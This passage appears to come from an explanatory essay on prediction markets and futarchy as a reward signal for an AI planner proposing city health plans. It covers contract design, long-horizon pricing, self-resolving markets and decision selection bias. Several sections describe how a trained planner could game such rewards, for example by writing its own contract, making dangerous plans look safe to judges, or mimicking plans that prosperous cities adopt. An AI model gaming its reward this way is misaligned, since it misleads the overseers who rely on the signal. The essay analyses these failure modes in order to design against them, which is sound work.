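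A developer could at least stop the planner from writing its own contract and use the same wording for every plan. The developer could also open two markets with identical wording but different judges. If plan A trades at $0.58 under one judge and $0.70 under the other, the 12-cent difference comes from something other than the plan's expected effect on asthma. But comparing the prices would not reveal a blind spot that both judges share.

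### Outcomes that nobody can collect on

Some contracts cannot pay on the event that matters most. Kalshi had a market on whether Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, would leave office before 1 March 2026. US and Israeli airstrikes killed him on 28 February. Many traders expected "Yes" to pay $1, but the contract excluded departure by death, and Kalshi settled it at the last price before he died. Bloomberg Law's *Kalshi Sued Over Death Carveout in Iran Leader Prediction Market* (2026) reports that traders in the $54 million market filed a proposed class action, claiming that Kalshi had not adequately disclosed the exclusion. DL News reported that Kalshi's chief executive apologised to users but stood by the rule. According to DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash*, the company filed an amendment on 2 March to add settlement at the last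 price before death to its rulebook.

The exclusion also changes the forecast. Suppose a leader has a 15% chance of dying in office, a 5% chance of leaving alive and an 80% chance of staying. Settling at the last price works much like a refund, so traders who know the rule ignore the 15% and pay about 6 cents. Anyone who read that price as the chance of a new leader would underestimate it by about 14 percentage points.

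A "Yes" share on human extinction never pays anyone who can spend the money, so its price stays near zero whatever the risk. *Issues with Futarchy*, a critique written at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, predicts that markets would seriously undervalue such risks. In a conditional market, this would reward the wrong plan. For example, on a welfare measure that runs from 0 to 1, plan X might reach 0.90 if humanity survives but carry a 10% chance of killing everyone, while plan Y would reach 0.85 safely. Traders care only about the worlds in which they get paid, so plan X trades at $0.90 and wins, even though its expected welfare is only 0.81 when extinction counts as zero.

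"Futarchy Fix", the 2017 post that treated a futarchy as an agent, presents this as the extreme case of a more general problem, which is that prices misstate probabilities whenever the value of money depends on the outcome. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening and would halve what a dollar can buy. A trader who pays P for a "Yes" share stands to gain 1 − P in half-value dollars or lose P in full-value ones. These balance when P is one third, so the share trades at about 33 cents instead of 50.

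The post proposes correcting for this with further conditional markets on the value of money. If those show that a dollar would buy half as much after the event, an analyst can double the odds implied by the original market's price, from 1:2 to 1:1, and recover the 50% probability. The original market doesn't need to change. The correction fails for extinction, because money would then be worth nothing, so the price would be zero and multiplying it would not help. It may also miss other reasons to hold a contract. *Issues with Futarchy* gives the example of a company that buys "Yes" on a tax rise as insurance, which pushes the price up even if the purchasing power of money stays the same.

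"Futarchy Fix" proposes settling bets on extinction before the disaster happens. A trusted body would estimate how many people a given plague, war or AI system would kill, and contracts would pay according to its findings. The post compares this to bets on fundamental physics, which have to be settled by a peer-reviewed article because nobody can settle them by looking at a particle. Its author concedes that judging existential risk is hard and suggests starting with a minimal system. Under this proposal, the price would forecast the body's opinion, so a planner could profit by making a dangerous plan look safe to its members.

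One commenter doubted that markets ignore extinction. They argued that a 10% chance of everyone dying on a known date should reduce the value of contracts for food delivered after that date by about 10%, so analysts could infer the risk from the drop. Someone replied that a rational market would behave this way, but nobody could make much money by correcting an irrational one, because a trader who foresaw the disaster would gain only by enjoying more of their wealth beforehand. Another commenter noted that the stock market's behaviour around the Cuban missile crisis was not encouraging.

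A commenter also suggested using models to settle claims that a policy would cause a catastrophe. Anyone making such a claim would have to supply a short computer program that fitted the data so far, and opponents would supply one that showed no risk. This could also settle bets about policies that nobody tries, which would otherwise be refunded. The commenter had not worked out how the payments would operate, and a short program that fits past data can still be badly wrong about an unprecedented event.

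### Clear measures and meaningful ones

The repaired asthma contract should settle cleanly, but it still pays on admissions, while the city wants less severe asthma. *Issues with Futarchy* describes a trade-off between measures that are hard to manipulate and measures that capture what people care about. A survey question about how well people feel comes close to measuring what matters, but interested firms could bribe the pollsters or run campaigns to change what people mean by "well". In another example from the post, colleges that care only about an official ranking would pay people to apply so as to look selective. If the ranking committee switched to graduates' earnings, which are harder to fake, a college might close every department except engineering and computer science.

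A broader asthma contract could pay on a panel's assessment of 1,000 randomly chosen residents, covering their breathing, their sleep and the days they missed at school or work. Moving patients from admission to observation would not raise the payout. But the panel would make mistakes. If it ruled "Yes" 80% of the time when asthma had improved enough and 20% of the time when it had not, a plan that raised the true chance of success by 10 points would raise the price by 6 cents rather than 10. That is a weaker reward for good work, but still better than paying plan C an extra 50 cents for no good work.

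*Issues with Futarchy* also suggests a compromise in which a policy must clearly improve one part of the welfare measure and not be predicted to worsen any other. The city could reward a plan based on the admissions price unless other markets predicted more asthma deaths or missed school days. That would block a plan that cut admissions by keeping sick people out of hospital. It would not block plan C under the original contract, because plan C's patients are no worse off than before. To block plan C, the city would also have to require improvement on a second measure, and some good plans would not meet that requirement.

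## Keeping prices informative when the outcome is years away

A trader who buys a "Yes" share in plan A gets nothing back until the health statistics office publishes its figure for year five. The same money could earn interest elsewhere, and over five years that interest can easily exceed what the trader would gain by correcting the price.

### The cost of waiting

If a safe investment pays 5% a year, $1 grows to 1.05⁵, or about $1.276, over five years, so a bet is worth making only if its expected gain is at least 27.6%. At 55 cents, a "Yes" share is worth buying only for traders who think plan A has at least a 0.55 × 1.276, or about 70%, chance of success. A "No" share costs 45 cents and is worth buying only for those who think the chance of failure is at least 57%, which puts the chance of success at 43% or lower. Traders whose estimates fall between 43% and 70% do better with the safe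 investment, so they have no reason to move the price.

A subsidy has to be large to overcome this. The trade that was worth about $470 on average with b at $10,000 costs about $4,055, and that money would earn about $1,120 in interest.

Waiting costs also push prices towards the middle. When "Yes" trades below about 22 cents, a "No" share costs more than 78 cents and cannot gain 27.6% even if the plan is certain to fail, so nobody pushes the price lower. Similarly, the "Yes" price for a plan that is certain to succeed stops rising at about 78 cents. If the market opens at 50 cents, the price stays there for every plan with a chance of success between 36% and 64%. A planner trained on these prices would receive the same reward for a plan with a 40% chance of success as for one with a 60% chance.

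The refund in a conditional market doesn't help much, because traders can profit only from the plan the city adopts, and the money they bet on that plan stays tied up for the full five years.

Traders can sell early, but their buyers will also discount the payout for the time left to wait. If everyone agrees that plan A has a 70% chance, a share might trade at 55 cents today, 58 cents in a year and 67 cents with a year to go, which gives each owner 5% a year. A developer could look for prices that climb steadily like this without any news about the plan.

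Prices far from settlement are also pulled toward 50% in real markets. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that on Kalshi and Polymarket, these prices were too low for favourites and too high for long shots in every subject it compared. *Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets* (2024) cites a market on the forecasting site Manifold that put the chance of aliens being real at 4%. A trader who bets against aliens at that price ties up 96 cents for years to gain 4 cents.

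### Paying interest on bets

The obvious remedy is to pay traders for waiting. If the $1 payout grew by 4% a year, a trader who could earn 5% elsewhere would stay out of the market only if they put the probability of the outcome between 53% and 58%. But a trader who expected 10% a year from shares would still stay out if they put it anywhere between 40% and 73%.

Long Bets, a site for public wagers, already does something like this. It invests the stakes of bets lasting two years or more in a conservative fund, then gives the stakes and returns to the winner's chosen charity, according to *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*.

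Kalshi began paying interest on open bets in October 2024, and Polymarket followed in September 2025. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) gives their rates as 3.25% and 4%. Both pay interest on the current value of a bet rather than on the original stake. If a trader buys 1,000 shares at 50 cents and the price drops to 25 cents, the trader earns interest on $250 instead of $500.

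Too few long markets have settled since then to show whether interest makes prices more accurate, so Maresca ran a simulation. Each market had ten traders with $10,000 each, all played by OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Maresca instructed half of them to have a high tolerance for risk and half a medium one. The event's true probability was either 5% or 95%. The traders did not know this probability, but each saw the results of 200 random draws made with it. They traded for ten rounds and then divided their remaining cash between a safe investment and a risky one modelled on the stock market.

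The event was either four days or two years away, and the market either paid interest or did not. Maresca ran each of the four combinations 100 times. The safe investment returned 0.044% over four days and 8% over two years, but traders had the same information about the event in both cases. Interest made almost no difference to accuracy or participation over four days, so the table leaves out the four-day market with interest.

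| | Four days, no interest | Two years, no interest | Two years, with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the final price | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
| Share of wealth in the market at the end | 74.9% | 16.9% | 61.6% |
| Total trading | $135,000 | $120,000 | $157,000 |
| Final gap between buying and selling prices | 1.3 cents | 2.7 cents | 2.3 cents |

The longer wait added 0.72 percentage points to the error, and interest removed about 83% of that increase. Without interest, the price also ended up further from the traders' own average estimate, because they had better uses for their money than correcting a price they knew was wrong.

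Maresca had expected a much larger error. A theoretical model predicted about 6 points, and a 2013 study by Page and Clemen found biases of 4.7 to 10.9 points in markets more than 100 days from settlement on Intrade, an earlier exchange. Maresca suggests the problem may be overstated, partly because distant events are harder to predict and data from real markets cannot separate this difficulty from the cost of waiting.

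The simulation can separate the two only because its traders get information without having to look for it. With 200 draws, a typical trader's estimate would be within about two points of the truth before trading began. Somebody betting on the asthma plan might have to spend weeks talking to clinics, and the simulation doesn't test whether anyone would do that work for a payment five years away. Maresca also prompted every trader in every round, whereas real traders can ignore a market. In the pilot runs, traders with a low tolerance for risk mostly ignored the market, and Maresca dropped them. The results are therefore good evidence that interest makes traders more willing to hold distant bets, but weaker evidence that a real five-year market would be accurate.

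A developer who uses AI traders could give them nothing else to invest in. That would remove the cost of waiting, but the developer would still not learn which traders were right until year five.

### A chain of short markets

*Iterative Prediction Markets* proposes splitting the wait across a series of shorter markets, created automatically by a platform, with each forecasting the next one's price. For plan A, the first market would run for a year and then pay the second market's price at that time. The second would pay the third's price a year later, and so on until the fifth, which would pay according to the admissions record.

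A trader who thinks the probability is 70% could buy at 55 cents in the first market. If other traders also put it at 70% by the end of the year, the trader would collect 70 cents, a gain of 27% in one year instead of five.

That works only if the others later come to agree. According to a discussion of *higher order forecasts*, an ordinary market should already offer the same opportunity, because a trader who expects the price to rise can buy now and sell later. If traders in every market in the chain insist on earning 5%, the five discounts compound to the same 27.6% as before. A chain would therefore still need to pay interest or make small corrections more profitable.

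A suggestion published on Astral Codex Ten is to let people bet on the range in which a later price will fall. Suppose a share costs 20 cents and pays $1 if the price a year from now is between 60 and 65 cents. A trader who puts the chance at 30% expects a 50% gain in a year, so the 5% interest they could earn elsewhere is much less of an obstacle.

Prices in the chain can also drift away from what traders believe about a plan, because only the last market depends on what happened to asthma admissions. Suppose traders think plan A has a 55% chance of success but expect enthusiastic press coverage to keep next year's price at 80 cents. Buying at 70 cents is then profitable, even though they think the price is too high. The final market should prevent this if traders in every market reason backwards from it. Traders in the fourth market won't pay 80 cents if they expect the fifth to open at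 55, traders in the third won't pay more than they expect the fourth to pay, and so on back to today. But traders in the first market would have to trust four later groups to reason this way. The planner's reward would come from that first market, the one furthest from the recorded admissions, so training might favour plans that will still sound impressive in a year.

Without a final market, nothing would correct the drift. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a market that settles on its own final price as a bubble with no fundamental value. The review discusses a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which the organisers settled at the final prices because the replications took too long. The prices predicted 75% of the replications correctly, but this does not show that markets settled this way work, because the traders had expected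 to be paid according to the actual results.

### Paying against a later forecast

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that never needs the outcome. It works like this:

1. A trader sees all the earlier forecasts and replaces the latest one with a new forecast.
2. The market then ends with a small fixed probability, such as 2%. Otherwise another trader takes a turn.
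3. When the market ends, the last forecast takes the place of the outcome.
4. The last few traders receive a flat fee. Everyone else earns money for moving the forecast towards the final one, or loses money for moving it away.

If a trader changes the forecast from q₀ to q and the final forecast is r, the trader's score is

r × ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))

This is the logarithmic scoring rule with a probability in place of a yes-or-no result. At $10,000 per point of score, a trader who raises the market's estimate for plan A from 55% to 70% gains about $340 if the final forecast is 68% and loses about $820 if it is 50%.

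The flat fee keeps traders near the end from profiting by lying. Srinivasan and colleagues give the example of a trader who believes the probability is 49% and knows that only one poorly informed trader will follow. If the first trader reports 49%, the second will roughly agree. But if the first reports 99% and the second believes it, they will agree on a far more confident forecast, which scores much better under a rule that rewards agreement.

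A trader gains less by lying when more traders follow, because each brings their own information. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the most a trader can expect to distort the final forecast shrinks by at least a constant factor with each additional informed trader. If that factor were 0.9, 44 more traders would reduce the limit to a hundredth of its original size. With enough traders between each scored forecast and the last one, reporting honestly is the best strategy for anyone who expects the others to do the same.

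The proof assumes that traders are rational and start from the same prior beliefs, and that each has some information about the outcome. It also assumes that, for any given outcome, what one trader knows is independent of what the others know. A pharmacist and a school nurse might nearly meet this last condition, but fifty traders who read the same press release would not. Copies of one language model would be worse, since they are likely to share the same mistakes, and the market would pay the earlier copies when the last one repeated their error.

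Honesty is also not the only stable outcome. If every trader expects the others to report 80% whatever they know, reporting 80% is the best response. Everyone except the first trader then earns nothing from the scoring rule, so this outcome is less attractive than honest trading. But it requires no research, and the proof doesn't account for the cost of research. Srinivasan and colleagues had not tested the design on real people and called such tests the most important next step.

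Some experimental evidence supports a related method. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes splitting skilled forecasters into separate teams and paying each person for predicting the other team's median forecast. In the paper's example, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could all answer zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they would get the prize in each case as long as they agreed. But if everyone knows that one of them always does the serious modelling, the others have to do it too.

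The method also discourages forecasters from using information that the other team may lack. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams for this reason. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is a 0.5% chance that the whole team will miss it.

In a test of the method, 1,284 people answered ten questions on topics such as the weather, oil prices and Covid cases. Those rewarded for predicting an expert panel's answers were about as accurate as those rewarded for predicting the truth, and both groups were more accurate than people who weren't rewarded for accuracy. Rewarding the truth worked slightly better on a second measure, which covered each person's full range of estimates.

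This is encouraging, but all the answers were known within a month. The experts on the panel were also competing for a prize based on the correct answers, so the experiment did not show what happens when everyone is paid only for agreeing.

A developer could keep forecasts partly tied to the truth by choosing one contract in ten at random after trading ends and settling it on the year-five record. A trader who believes 55% but expects a final forecast of 80% would then do best by reporting 77.5%. If all the traders believe 55% and adjust like this, the only stable forecast is 55%. However, the incentive to move towards the truth is weak, and traders whose contracts go to year five would again need interest on their money.

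### The record on long-range forecasts

None of these designs can produce a good five-year forecast unless some traders can make one, and there is little evidence on whether any can. The best human record belongs to the superforecasters, people who excelled in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) reports that over four years and more than 400 questions, superforecasters' average errors on the quadratic score were 25% to 70% lower than those of several comparison groups, including a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

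But the organisers chose questions that would settle soon and whose answers seemed neither very likely nor very unlikely. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had tested whether the same methods work for rare, extreme events. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock accept that any improvement might be modest and limited to the next one to five years. The asthma contract is at the far end of that range.

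AI forecasters have improved quickly, again mostly on questions that resolve soon. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that leading models appeared to beat the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus but were well behind its experts. By mid-2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the best AI systems and the best people were too close to rank clearly. People took the top two places in a recent Metaculus tournament, and an AI system built by the company Preseen came third.

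The same article includes three forecasts of the chance that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. An AI system from the company FutureSearch took five minutes, cost $8 and gave 7%. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5% to 10%. At that price, research could be worthwhile even when the payoff is distant. But the agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, since all three may have relied on the same public information. A self-resolving market would still reward them for agreeing, long before the outcome is known in 2040.

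The city could check its traders sooner by also asking them to forecast asthma admissions in the first year. That would identify traders who understand how quickly hospitals can carry out a plan, but those traders may not know whether its effects will last.

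## Making the conditional price reflect the effect of the action

A perfectly accurate conditional price can still mislead the city about a plan's effect. The price is a forecast of asthma admissions in cases where the city adopts the plan, and those cases may differ from the others in ways unrelated to the plan.

### A plan that does nothing

Suppose plan F has no effect on asthma. The local economy is equally likely to be good or bad over the five years. In a good economy, more families can afford to repair damp homes, and the city meets its target with probability 0.7. In a bad economy, the probability is 0.3. Plan F is expensive, and officials, but not traders, will see the latest tax receipts before the vote. The city adopts the plan with probability 0.8 if the economy is good and 0.2 if it is bad. The table shows the average result in 1,000 such cities.

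| | Good economy | Bad economy | Cities that meet the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| City adopts plan F | 280 of 400 succeed | 30 of 100 succeed | 310 of 500, or 62% |
| City rejects plan F | 70 of 100 succeed | 120 of 400 succeed | 190 of 500, or 38% |

The contract should therefore trade at $0.62 conditional on the city adopting plan F and at $0.38 conditional on the city not adopting it. The prices differ by $0.24, even though the city's chance is 50% whether or not it adopts the plan.

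Traders who know that plan F is useless cannot make money by closing this gap. If they sold "Yes" shares in the adoption market at 50 cents, they would lose an average of 12 cents a share if the city adopted the plan, because 62% of cities that adopt it meet the target.

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, an essay arguing that the problem is fatal, splits the gap into two parts. If the plan has the same effect in any economy, the gap is

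(g − b) × (h − k) + effect of the plan

Here g and b are the chances of success without the plan in a good and a bad economy, h is the chance that the economy is good if the city adopts the plan, and k is the chance that it is good if the city rejects it. For plan F, the gap is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0 = 0.24, or 24 points. If the plan cut the chance of success by 10 points, the gap would still be 14 points in its favour. According to the essay, the first term is largest when traders are least sure about the economy, which is also when the city has most to learn from them.

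Hanson's 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, list this among the potential problems and call it decision selection bias. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 forum post, illustrates it with a presidential election. The blogger Dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, compares it to the warning that correlation does not imply causation. In statisticians' notation, the market estimates P(success | adopt), the success rate among cities that adopt a plan, but the city needs P(success | do(adopt)), the rate if somebody made a city adopt it.

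The blogger later restated the argument with a hypothetical in which Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, is wondering whether to fire Elon Musk. She opens two markets on the share price in six months, one conditional on his being fired and the other on his staying. A low price in the first market might mean only that the board would fire him if the shares fell. Denholm can rule that out by asking about a dismissal next week, before most of the six months has passed. But suppose traders think a new chief executive would be slightly better, and have heard a rumour that Denholm hates Musk and wants to ruin him. Firing him would make the rumour more believable, and a chair who wanted to ruin Musk might damage Tesla too. The price conditional on firing him could then be lower than the price conditional on his staying, even though firing him would itself help the company.

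### Telling traders what the decision maker knows

Hanson replies that the bias arises only when new information appears after traders have set the prices and somebody then uses it to decide. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he advises decision makers to reveal what they know or trade on it themselves. He also suggests announcing the moment of decision, measuring prices over a short period around it, and paying traders more for information just beforehand.

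This works for plan F if officials publish the tax receipts while trading is still open. Both contracts then rise to $0.70 if the economy is good or fall to $0.30 if it is bad, so the gap between them disappears. In general, traders must know everything that influences both the decision and the outcome. Officials can publish tax receipts, but Denholm is unlikely to disclose a grudge, so traders may not know about it.

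Letting officials trade is less reliable. An official who knows that the economy is good, and that the city will certainly adopt plan F, can profit by buying "Yes" in the adoption market until the price reaches $0.70. The official has no reason to buy in the rejection market, because the exchange will refund every bet there. Unless other traders work out what the adoption price implies and correct the rejection price, the city will see $0.70 for adoption and $0.38 for rejection, a wider gap than before.

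Hanson also argues that the bias will seldom reverse a decision. He describes a case in which a company should dismiss its chief executive but the conditional prices imply that it should keep him, and then shows many variations in which the prices imply the right decision. The examples show that a reversal requires particular conditions, but because the distributions are hypothetical, they do not show how often real decisions meet those conditions.

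### Letting the price decide

If the city promised to adopt whichever plan had the higher price, officials' private knowledge would no longer matter. But traders might still learn something before the market closed. In the blogger's example, coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. After trading closes, someone flips the coin with the higher price, and its contract pays $1 if it lands heads. The exchange refunds bets on the other coin.

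Coin A is the better choice, but a trader who expects others to discover the truth about coin B should pay more for B's contract than for A's. If B always lands heads, its price will rise, the flip will go ahead and the contract will pay. If B always lands tails, its price will collapse and the trader will get a refund.

Bolton Bailey, a user of the forecasting site Manifold, ran this as a real market and arranged to reveal the nature of coin B 24 hours before the close. According to *Experiments with Futarchy*, from Manifold's newsletter, traders quickly pushed coin B to 90%. Another user tried to correct the price by adding derivative markets, but failed. The 90% price is close to what the argument predicts. If traders thought there was a 10% chance that the wrong coin would win after the reveal, a contract on B would be worth about 93 cents.

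The newsletter calls the test artificial and compares it to condemning republics because of gerrymandering. It objects that real decisions don't come with exact odds and seldom come with a promise to reveal the answer just before the choice. The second objection is weaker than it looks, because important results are sometimes scheduled to arrive shortly before a decision. If plan B relied on a new inhaler whose trial results were due a week before the city's decision, traders would be in much the same position as Bailey's.

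The price of coin B was wrong for most of the trading period but right by the close, when it mattered, so the experiment does not show that the market would have chosen badly. The blogger replied with a version in which nobody knows when the market will close. Each day, someone draws a number from 1 to 30. A 1 ends the market, a 2 reveals the nature of coin B, and any other number changes nothing.

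The market is equally likely to end before or after the truth comes out. If it ends before, coin B is flipped because it has the higher price, and it lands heads 59% of the time. If the market ends after, B is flipped only if it always lands heads. A contract on B is therefore worth 0.59 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59), or about 74 cents. Half the time, the market will choose B even though it is one percentage point less likely than coin A to land heads. The mistake could be much larger. By the same calculation, a contract on a trick coin with only a 45% chance of heads would be worth 62 cents, which is still more than a contract on coin A.

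Hanson concedes that both versions produce badly biased prices. His remedy for the second is to open a new market before each possible decision, with coin A, coin B and waiting as the options. A contract on B would then pay only if somebody flipped B now, before learning more, so it would be worth 59 cents, less than a contract on A. A city could do the same by holding a market every quarter and including waiting as an option alongside the plans.

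*Futarchy is parasitic* argues that even this would fail, because traders can create the bias themselves. Its example is a proposal to build a giant bronze bull in Times Square for half a billion dollars. The bull would do slightly more harm than good, but traders might believe that a market would approve it only in a strong economy. This belief would be self-fulfilling, because traders would then pay more for contracts conditional on approval, which would get the bull approved.

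However, the essay's mathematical model assumes this link between approval and the economy rather than deriving it from what traders know. Suppose a belief of this kind has set the prices for the harmful version of plan F at 52 cents for adoption and 38 cents for rejection. Trading is about to close, the prices will decide whether the city adopts the plan, and nobody has anything more to learn about the economy. The city's real chances are 40% with the plan and 50% without it. Traders can profit by selling adoption shares at any price above 40 cents. A trader with enough money can then buy rejection shares until they cost 41 cents, which makes the city reject the plan and leaves the trader holding shares worth 50 cents each.

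Deciding by price can work if traders know when the market will close, no important information arrives at the last moment, and somebody has enough money to change the result. The bronze bull problem is more serious when many small traders each know a little about the economy and their trades are still revealing that knowledge when the market closes.

Manifold users also used a market to play rock-paper-scissors against a player called Tumbles. Before each round, Tumbles chose a move and posted an encrypted record of it. Traders then bet on whether their side would win the match if it played rock, paper or scissors, and their side played the move with the highest price. Tumbles could bet too, except in the last 12 hours of a round. Tumbles lost the match 4–3. A player who chose at random would win half of such matches, so this result is almost no evidence of whether the prices were any good.

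*Futarchy is parasitic* cites Cowgill and Zitzewitz's study of internal markets at Ford, where employees bet on whether customers would like a proposed car feature if Ford tested it. Features with low and middling prices did much worse than their prices implied, and the essay suggests this was because traders assumed Ford would test only promising ideas. But the researchers later learned that Ford had not shown some of these features to customers and may have refunded the bets. Counting those refunds as failures could have produced the same pattern.

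### Paying only when chance decides

Changing the contract doesn't remove the bias. In *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* (2025), Bailey proposes replacing refunds with shares that pay on a combination of decision and outcome. For plan F, a share that pays if the city adopts the plan and meets its target would cost 31 cents, and a share that pays if the city adopts the plan, whether or not it meets the target, would cost 50 cents. Dividing the first price by the second gives 62%, as before. The design lets traders withdraw some profits before the decision, but Bailey does not claim that it settles the argument about causation.

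According to a proof from the same source as the coin example, no payment formula can make traders always bid what they believe about an action's effect if the exchange refunds them whenever the final price is too low. Two traders might agree about everything that happens in cities that adopt plan F but disagree about what the plan would have done in the others. Every formula gives them the same expected payment for any given bid, so they make the same bids even though they disagree about the plan's average effect. The proof covers a single market, and a city comparing plans only needs to rank them correctly, but the coin example shows that the ranking can also be wrong.

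Random assignment avoids this problem by changing which cities count. Dynomight's version uses a 20-sided die. If it lands on 1 to 19, everyone gets a refund and the decision maker chooses freely. If it lands on 20, the bets stand and a coin flip determines the action. Because the economy cannot influence a coin flip, both contracts on plan F would trade at $0.50.

Randomising a few decisions does little to correct the prices unless the condition separates random decisions from ordinary ones. Suppose the city let a coin decide 5% of the time but settled every contract as usual. The gap for plan F would shrink only from 24 points to 22.8. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests a less disruptive scheme that randomly rejects 5% of the changes the market has accepted. If the rejection contract covered every rejection, its price would rise only from $0.38 to about $0.39. But if it covered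 only the random rejections, it would trade at $0.62, the same as the adoption contract. The equal prices would correctly indicate that the plan has no effect in the cities that would otherwise adopt it.

The forum post *No Futarchy Doesn't Have This EDT Flaw* proposes making just 0.1% of decisions at random. It also suggests that real decision makers are already erratic enough for ordinary prices to reflect some of an action's true effect. That is true, but the 22.8-point gap shows that a little randomness doesn't help much when every decision counts towards settlement.

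The main problem is that traders will not work for a payment they will almost certainly not receive. The post proposes making the subsidy 1,000 times larger. A sponsor who wanted to spend $10,000 would promise $10 million, and could pay an insurer slightly more than $10,000 to cover the risk. A commenter suggested running 1,000 markets and choosing one at random to settle, which would make the insurer unnecessary.

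*Futarchy is parasitic* objects that the bias will return once decision makers act on the prices. This does not follow, because their choices affect only the cases in which everyone gets a refund. The paper's stronger objection is that a company that wants a contract can push up its own price, knowing that it will probably get its money back.

### What an AI system would learn

A developer might reward the planner with a price conditional on a city's reviewers accepting the plan and putting it into practice. Reviewers deploy plans they already believe in, when they consider the circumstances suitable. The price includes the effect of those circumstances, so the planner can raise its reward by writing plans that resemble the ones deployed in prosperous cities.

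The table compares three plans, again with a good or bad economy equally likely and hidden from traders.

| Plan | Real effect on the chance of success | Chance of deployment in a good and a bad economy | Price if deployed | Price if chosen by lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impressive new asthma centre | None | 0.8 and 0.2 | $0.62 | $0.50 |
| Routine leaflets | None | 0.5 and 0.5 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
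| Emergency help for a city short of money | Up 10 points | 0.2 and 0.8 | $0.48 | $0.60 |

Training on the deployment price would reward the planner more for proposing the useless asthma centre than for proposing the only plan that works. The planner would receive more reward for whatever wording and level of ambition prosperous cities tend to accept, even if it did not understand the economy or intend to deceive anyone.

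Careful reviewers cause a further problem, similar to the one with coin B. Suppose a plan has a 45% chance of being excellent and is otherwise worthless, and reviewers will find out which before deploying it. Traders will pay close to $1, because reviewers will reject the plan if it is worthless and the traders will get a refund. A reliable plan with an 80% chance of success would earn less. Training would then favour risky plans and rely on reviewers to reject the bad ones, which is harmless only if they catch every one.

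### Random deployment among acceptable plans

A developer could repair the price with a lottery that never deploys anything the reviewers object to:

1. The planner submits several plans for a city, and reviewers remove any they consider unsafe or unreasonable.
2. Traders price each remaining plan on the condition that the lottery picks it.
3. When trading closes, a public draw enters the city in the lottery with a probability of 10%.
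4. In a lottery city, a second draw picks the plan, using odds fixed before trading began, and the contracts on that plan settle on the year-five record. In every other city, the exchange refunds all bets immediately and reviewers choose for themselves.

The planner's reward is the lottery price, which is available as soon as trading closes. This price corrects the ranking in the table because the draw is unrelated to the economy. It also removes the bonus for long shots, since the reviewers' later checks no longer decide which bets stand. Random choice can help with a separate problem by discouraging traders from misreporting to influence a decision.

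Some selection can remain even with a lottery. If reviewers allow the emergency plan only in poor cities, its lottery price will be low because those cities are poor. The developer should therefore compare plans within one city, perhaps by subtracting the price of carrying on as before. Reviewers should be able to veto a plan for safety after the draw, but the contract should still settle as if the city had used the plan, because otherwise the vetoes would reintroduce selection. The price would then forecast the result of assigning the plan, including the chance that the city fails to carry it out.

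The developer could also use the lottery to measure the bias before any results come in. Traders would price each plan twice, once if the lottery picks it and once if reviewers do. For the asthma centre, the prices would be $0.50 and $0.62, so the measured bias would be $0.12. Checking prices against results would take longer. If ordinary prices implied a 24-point difference between two plans, the developer would need about 65 lottery cities per plan for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size. With one city in ten entering the lottery, that means about 1,300 cities in total and a five-year wait. Detecting a 5-point difference would take more than 1,500 lottery cities per plan.

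Residents lose little directly from the lottery. If reviewers would have chosen plan A at 55% and the lottery picks evenly between A and plan B at 45%, lottery cities lose 5 percentage points on average, or half a point across all cities. The effect on the market is larger. With two plans, each contract settles one time in 20, so a trade that was worth about $470 on average when settlement was certain is worth about $24. To restore its value, the sponsor would have to raise b, the number that sets the size of the subsidy, from $10,000 to $200,000. The sponsor could then lose about $139,000 in a lottery city, or about $14,000 per city on average. Traders would also have to put up 20 times as much money, although those in cities outside the lottery would get it back the same day.

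The lottery provides no evidence about the plans that reviewers remove at the start. If reviewers keep rejecting a good kind of plan because it looks strange, the planner will learn to stop proposing it. The developer could discover this mistake only by deploying some plans that the reviewers had judged unacceptable.

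## Choosing between actions without rewarding false forecasts

The lottery corrects the price only if traders report what they believe. A proper scoring rule normally gives forecasters their best expected score when they report honestly, but this relies on the outcome becoming known whatever they forecast. When the city uses forecasts to choose a plan, it sees the result of only that plan, and forecasters can influence which plan it chooses.

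### How picking the best forecast rewards lies

Suppose the city asks one forecaster about plans A and B, adopts the plan with the higher forecast and pays by the quadratic rule, 1 − (r − x)². The forecaster believes that plan A has a 60% chance of meeting the target and plan B only 10%. An honest forecast of probability p earns, on average,

1 − p(1 − p)

An accurate forecast has an expected score of 0.76 if the city adopts plan A and 0.91 if it adopts plan B. The score is higher for plan B because its failure is easy to predict. The forecaster can therefore report a 5% chance of success for plan A and 10% for plan B, and the city will adopt plan B. Nobody can score the false forecast for plan A, because the city never tries that plan. The forecaster's expected score rises by 0.15, and the city's chance of success drops from 60% to 10%.

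Othman and Sandholm first analysed this problem formally in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). They proved that if the decision maker always takes the option with the best forecast, no symmetric scoring rule can guarantee that the forecaster will reveal which option is best. A symmetric rule, such as the quadratic rule, treats all outcomes alike.

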